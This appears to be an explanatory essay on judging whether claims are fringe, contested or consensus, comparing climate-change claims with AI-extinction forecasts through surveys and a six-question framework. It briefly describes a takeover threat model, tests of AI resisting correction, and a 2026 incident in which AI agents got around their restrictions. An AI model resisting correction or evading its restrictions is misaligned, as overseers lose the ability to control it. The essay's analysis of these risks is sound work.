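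Collins and colleagues also describe "marshy ground" between the mainstream and the fringe. For long periods, physicists did not regard work on the foundations of quantum theory as respectable. Some of it later proved valuable for quantum computing and cryptography.

Many of the main ideas in AI safety developed on websites and in small institutes before university researchers and AI companies took them up. Those origins would once have made the ideas look fringe. They are weaker evidence of a fringe belief in AI than they would be in physics, because AI researchers have no established theory of how a machine more capable than people would behave, and so no settled framework for an outsider to reject.

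How people respond when a prediction fails is more revealing than whether evidence could refute their claim. People often suggest the second, simpler test, which the philosopher Karl Popper set for scientific claims, but Gordin (2017) points out that many fringe beliefs pass it. Believers in Bigfoot and people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, make precise predictions that could turn out false.

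### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Experts can agree for bad reasons. In 1956, leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses when they issued a joint report on atomic radiation. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public would not cope well with uncertainty. Miller uses the case in *When is consensus knowledge based?* to show that experts can reach a consensus whether or not their view is true.

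Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the experts share standards of evidence, several lines of evidence appear to agree, and the experts are socially diverse. A few dissenters do not matter much. These conditions come in degrees, and an outsider still has to judge whether the lines of evidence are really separate. AI researchers fall short on shared standards, because some find long theoretical arguments persuasive and others want experiments.

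In his 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes treating a claim as settled when at least 95% of the relevant scientists, in a large and diverse international community, would state it without hedging. He then helped build a network to survey scientists. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues describe its first large test in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*. In June 2023, academics at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists, mostly at their own institutions, a single question that took about ten seconds to answer: how far did they agree that science has established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes Covid-19?

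About a third of those surveyed (6,807) replied, more than twice the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and 93.2% of them agreed. That is below 95%, so applying the 95% rule directly to this result would leave the cause of Covid-19 an open question.

Some of the shortfall came from the wording. Only 78% agreed at CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, but more than 99% agreed when the team later asked scientists there about a Spanish sentence without the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". Agreement also fell during the survey, from 95.2% at the halfway point to an implied rate of about 89% among later respondents.

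The score also depends on whether the analyst counts neutral answers and gives extra weight to strong ones. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend treating 93% as a baseline for their method and comparing later surveys with it. That is sensible, but it means a 95% threshold set for one kind of survey cannot be applied to another.

Petitions can mislead because they don't show what share of experts the signers make up. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, has collected over 1,000 signatures from "scientists", including surgeons and civil engineers. The world has at least 10 million scientists by that broad definition, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement.

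A survey about a forecast needs a different kind of statement, such as "the chance is at least 1%", because scientists can't agree or disagree with a bare figure like "5%". If 95% of them accepted that statement, they would have a consensus about a risk, even if their own estimates ran from 1% to 90%. The network, now called IASC, could ask such a question quickly, since it has provisional agreement from 80 institutions and the team estimates that it can reach about 50,000 scientists.

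### Six questions for six claims

Taken together, these proposals suggest six questions to ask about a claim:

1. What share of the relevant experts accept it?
2. Did they reach it independently?
3. Do its defenders answer their critics?
4. Do they publish their reasons where specialists can check them?
5. Have predictions based on the same thinking come true?
6. Do they explain how it would happen, and could evidence change their minds?

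The list leaves out motives, because people on every side of the climate and AI disputes have them. Credentials come under the first question.

The table applies the questions to three claims about climate change and three about AI. "Catastrophe" here means extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The entries are judgments based on the surveys, papers and forecasts in earlier sections, and another reader might judge several of them differently.

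| Claim | Experts who accept it | Independent routes | Answers critics | Published | Predictions | Mechanism open to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cause most of today's warming | Nearly all | Many | Yes | Very widely | Good | Yes |
| People do not cause it | Very few | Few | Rarely | Very little | Poor | Yes, but it failed |
| Warming will end humanity this century | Probably very few | Few | Rarely | Hardly at all | Untested | Vague |
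| AI carries at least a 3% risk of catastrophe | About half or more | Some | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Partly |
| AI will almost certainly kill everyone | Few | Few | Yes | Some | Untested | Partly |
| The risk from AI is effectively zero | An uncertain minority | Several | Sometimes | Some | Poor on AI progress | Partly |

It is easy to classify both the claim that people are causing global warming and the claim that they are not. Almost all climate researchers accept the first, several lines of evidence support it, and temperatures have kept rising. Supporters of the second have proposed other mechanisms, such as changes in cosmic rays, but these have not explained the warming. The second claim is a fringe belief even though it has a testable mechanism, so it is better not to rely on any one of the six questions.

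The claim that warming will end humanity this century is also fringe, even though it exaggerates a danger that scientists take seriously. No survey has measured support for it, but scientists who study the worst outcomes have called for more research without predicting extinction. The 97% consensus is that humans are causing global warming, so it doesn't support this claim. Researchers do debate the much weaker claim that warming could contribute to the collapse of societies.

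**A risk of at least a few per cent from AI** is a contested forecast. About half or more of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question gave a figure that high. They seem to have agreed partly independently, since respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Supporters publish their arguments and have spent weeks debating sceptics. The main difficulty is deciding which experts to count. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, gave a median of 0.38%, so the claim is a minority view if they are the relevant experts.

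Small polls are little help in telling a contested forecast from a fringe belief. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), The Conversation asked five experts that question, and three said no. If one of those three had said yes, the majority would have reversed. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could also honestly answer yes or no.

**Near-certain extinction** is the view on which the criteria conflict most. Few experts accept it. Even among 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, only nine gave catastrophe a chance of 70% or more. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald calls the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "objectively fringe". MacDonald cites a poll in which eight of ten AI experts thought an existential threat unlikely or extremely unlikely, and compares how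 often other researchers cite each person's work. MacDonald added LeCun to the doubters and Yudkowsky to the worried group, but left out Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose inclusion would have changed the comparison greatly.

The claim does have little support, but its defenders have published a book-length argument for it and answered many objections. They also describe a mechanism, in which companies train AI systems without understanding what goals the systems acquire, and a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals defeats any attempt to stop it. Researchers can test parts of this, such as whether AI systems resist correction, but not the final step.

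Some other arguments for near-certainty are less open to evidence. Roman Yampolskiy, who answered "near certain" in the poll MacDonald cites, argues that nobody can fully control an AI because it cannot correctly follow the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and vice versa. This shows that no agent, human or AI, can carry out every possible order, but it does not show that AI will kill anyone.

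Yudkowsky's claim is also conditional on someone building superintelligence. A person could put the chance of extinction at 95% if superintelligence is built and still see a 50% chance that people will prevent it from being built, for an overall risk of about 48%. The unconditional claim in the table is even harder to defend. It falls between a contested forecast and a fringe belief, with far less support than a contested forecast normally has but much more engagement with critics than a typical fringe belief.

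The view that there is **effectively no risk** has more respectable support, but fewer people may hold it than seem to. Many sceptics give estimates of around 0.1%, which would still mean millions of expected deaths. Scott Fahlman, an AI researcher, answered "extremely unlikely" in the same poll but added that nobody could call such a threat completely impossible for all time.

The doubters in that poll gave different reasons, which is some evidence that they formed their views independently. Some of those reasons now look weaker. Fahlman wrote that recent advances were in recognising patterns, not in planning or applying general knowledge, and did not expect AI capable of a takeover in the next couple of decades. Yingxu Wang expected that a protective layer of software would keep AI systems within limits, and that they might be unable to alter it. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident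 of 2026 got around their restrictions. Fahlman's other argument, that AI has no evolved desire to survive or dominate, is still disputed.

The number of questions a claim passes should not be treated as a score, because some questions matter more than others. Publication adds little credibility to a claim that specialists have examined and rejected, but one successful prediction may make an unpopular claim much more credible.

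### Does disagreement mean that the field is immature?

People who think AI is very dangerous sometimes use the lack of consensus as part of their case. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about what a machine will do, and they compare AI to alchemy. They write that immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can make systems more capable without understanding how they work. If physicists had been able to grow bombs in the same way, arguments among them while the explosions got larger would have been a reason to stop.

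The idea that disagreement shows a lack of knowledge is old. Miller notes that the Roman physician Galen thought philosophers lacked knowledge because, unlike mathematicians, they could not agree. Kant made a similar complaint about metaphysics.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their comparison by supposing that virtually every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have called global thermonuclear war a serious danger. But those scientists would have been agreeing about what such a war could do, not about how likely it was. Today's nuclear specialists understand the weapons very well, yet the middle half of their estimates of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Experts can therefore disagree about the probability of a disaster even when the science is mature, perhaps because it is difficult to predict what governments and companies will do.

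AI researchers also disagree about what a highly capable system would want and whether people could control it. That part of the dispute does fit the immaturity argument, so the lack of consensus should not comfort anyone. But it does not make extinction likely. If researchers understand too little to promise that AI is safe, they can't be nearly certain that it will kill everyone either.

### Does it mean that the danger is speculative?

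Sceptics argue that experts disagree because they are guessing about machines that do not exist. This is largely true of forecasts for 2100, and it resembles the argument that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

Consensus is a poor test of whether a claim is speculative, however. In Vickers's 2024 survey of astrobiologists, 86.5% agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere in the universe, though nobody has found any. Scientists can agree on a speculative claim if they reason in the same way from the same few facts. They can also disagree about things they have observed, such as the effects of Covid-19 lockdowns.

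Some parts of the argument are more speculative than others. Laboratory tests and the 2026 incident provide evidence on whether AI agents will break rules to reach a goal. No observation yet shows whether a much more capable system could permanently take over from people. The forecast that it never will is also speculative, so calling the subject speculative gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 0% to one of 5%.

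### The comparison with religion

Some critics describe concern about AI as a quasi-religious movement. They see in it a prophecy of the end of the world, a being with godlike powers, a small group of revered teachers, and a community whose members give money and change careers for the cause.

The resemblance to a religious movement does not show that the forecast is false, since a danger can be real whether a devout movement warns of it or a calm profession overlooks it. A better objection, based on Goldman's example of the guru, is that the worried experts may have copied their beliefs from a few leaders, in which case the number who agree would add little evidence.

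This is partly true. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had links to effective altruism, and many leaders in AI safety have read the same arguments and worked for organisations with the same funders. An outsider should therefore give the opinions of a hundred such people less weight than a hundred independent opinions.

But the estimates vary more than they would if people were copying a guru. The leaders surveyed in 2026 gave estimates from 5% to 95%, and Hinton has publicly lowered his since 2024. Most of the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey had no particular interest in the subject, and their median estimate was still 5%. The comparison with religion is therefore a reason to give less weight to agreement inside the AI safety community, especially agreement that doom is nearly certain. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that the risk is at least a few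 per cent.

The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. A researcher who dismisses AI risk because colleagues do provides no evidence beyond those colleagues' opinion.

### How far to defer

When the results of the 2022 tournament came out, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had to decide how much to defer to them. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, while the tournament's figures ranged from about 0.3% to 5%. He normally thinks it is acceptable to disagree with experts who have bad incentives or don't understand probability, but the organisers had tried to prevent bad incentives, and superforecasters are unlikely to misunderstand probability.

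Alexander describes two ways to respond to experts who disagree with him. On the "inside view", he would consider everything he knew, including their disagreement, and report whatever probability still seemed right. On the "outside view", he would think about people who reject expert opinion on vaccines or the Moon landing. He wishes they would defer to the experts, so it seems hypocritical not to defer himself.

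Alexander compromised by moving his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He went no further partly because Peter McCluskey, who took part in the debates, described the sceptics making arguments that Alexander had already heard and found weak.

If he took a weighted average of his own 33% and the tournament experts' median of 3%, his final answer of 22.5% gave the experts 35% of the weight (0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 3% = 22.5%). Equal weight would have produced 18%. Giving the superforecasters' 0.38% the same 35% weight would have produced 21.6%, so his answer depended much more on how much weight he gave his own estimate than on which group he chose.

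Alexander kept 65% of the weight on his own estimate, which looks high for one blogger against dozens of forecasters. Finding the experts' arguments weak isn't enough to justify that, since people who reject vaccines also find the experts' arguments weak. But Alexander disagreed with the median of a divided group, while people who reject vaccines dispute a conclusion that nearly all specialists share. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave extinction a chance of at least 12%, and the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 had a median of 25% for a somewhat wider outcome. Alexander's estimate was high, but some well-informed people gave higher ones.

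Mizrahi gives a more general reason not to defer in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, where he argues that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. The tournament is evidence against the strongest form of this view, since experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than educated members of the public on questions that have already been resolved. Nobody knows whether that advantage holds for forecasts about 2100, so it would be reasonable to defer a great deal on forecasts for next year but less on those for the end of the century.

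A person can hold an extreme estimate of AI risk only by giving almost no weight to the estimates of other informed people. Someone who thinks the risk is zero, but gives a 10% weight to the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, ends up at 0.5%. Someone who starts at 99% and does the same ends up at about 90%, which makes survival ten times as likely.

Deference can also create false agreement. If Alexander moves towards the experts and publishes only his new number, the next reader may count it as independent support for a lower estimate, although it is partly based on the same experts' views. Alexander suggests avoiding this double counting by acting on the outside view while keeping the inside estimate unchanged. Delphi studies can also avoid it by publishing everyone's first-round answers.

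### Why "not fringe" does not mean "true"

The six questions measure how people hold and defend a claim, which is only indirect evidence of whether the claim is true. Such evidence has been misleading before. From the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States and Britain tended to dismiss continental drift as hopeless, although the continents do move. Scientists in South Africa were more open to the idea. In the 18th century, respectable scientists explained heat as an invisible fluid called caloric, which does not exist. These cases do not justify favouring outsiders in general, because most ideas that specialists reject stay rejected, and few people remember them.

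The difference between "not fringe" and "true" is even greater for forecasts. Informed people who publish their reasons and answer objections can arrive at estimates of 0.1% and 25%. These differ by a factor of 250, so at least one must be a poor guide to the danger. Calling both contested means only that outsiders have no good grounds for dismissing either without looking at the arguments.

Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence of which estimate was better. A government can prepare for a 3% risk while correctly believing that the disaster will probably never happen.
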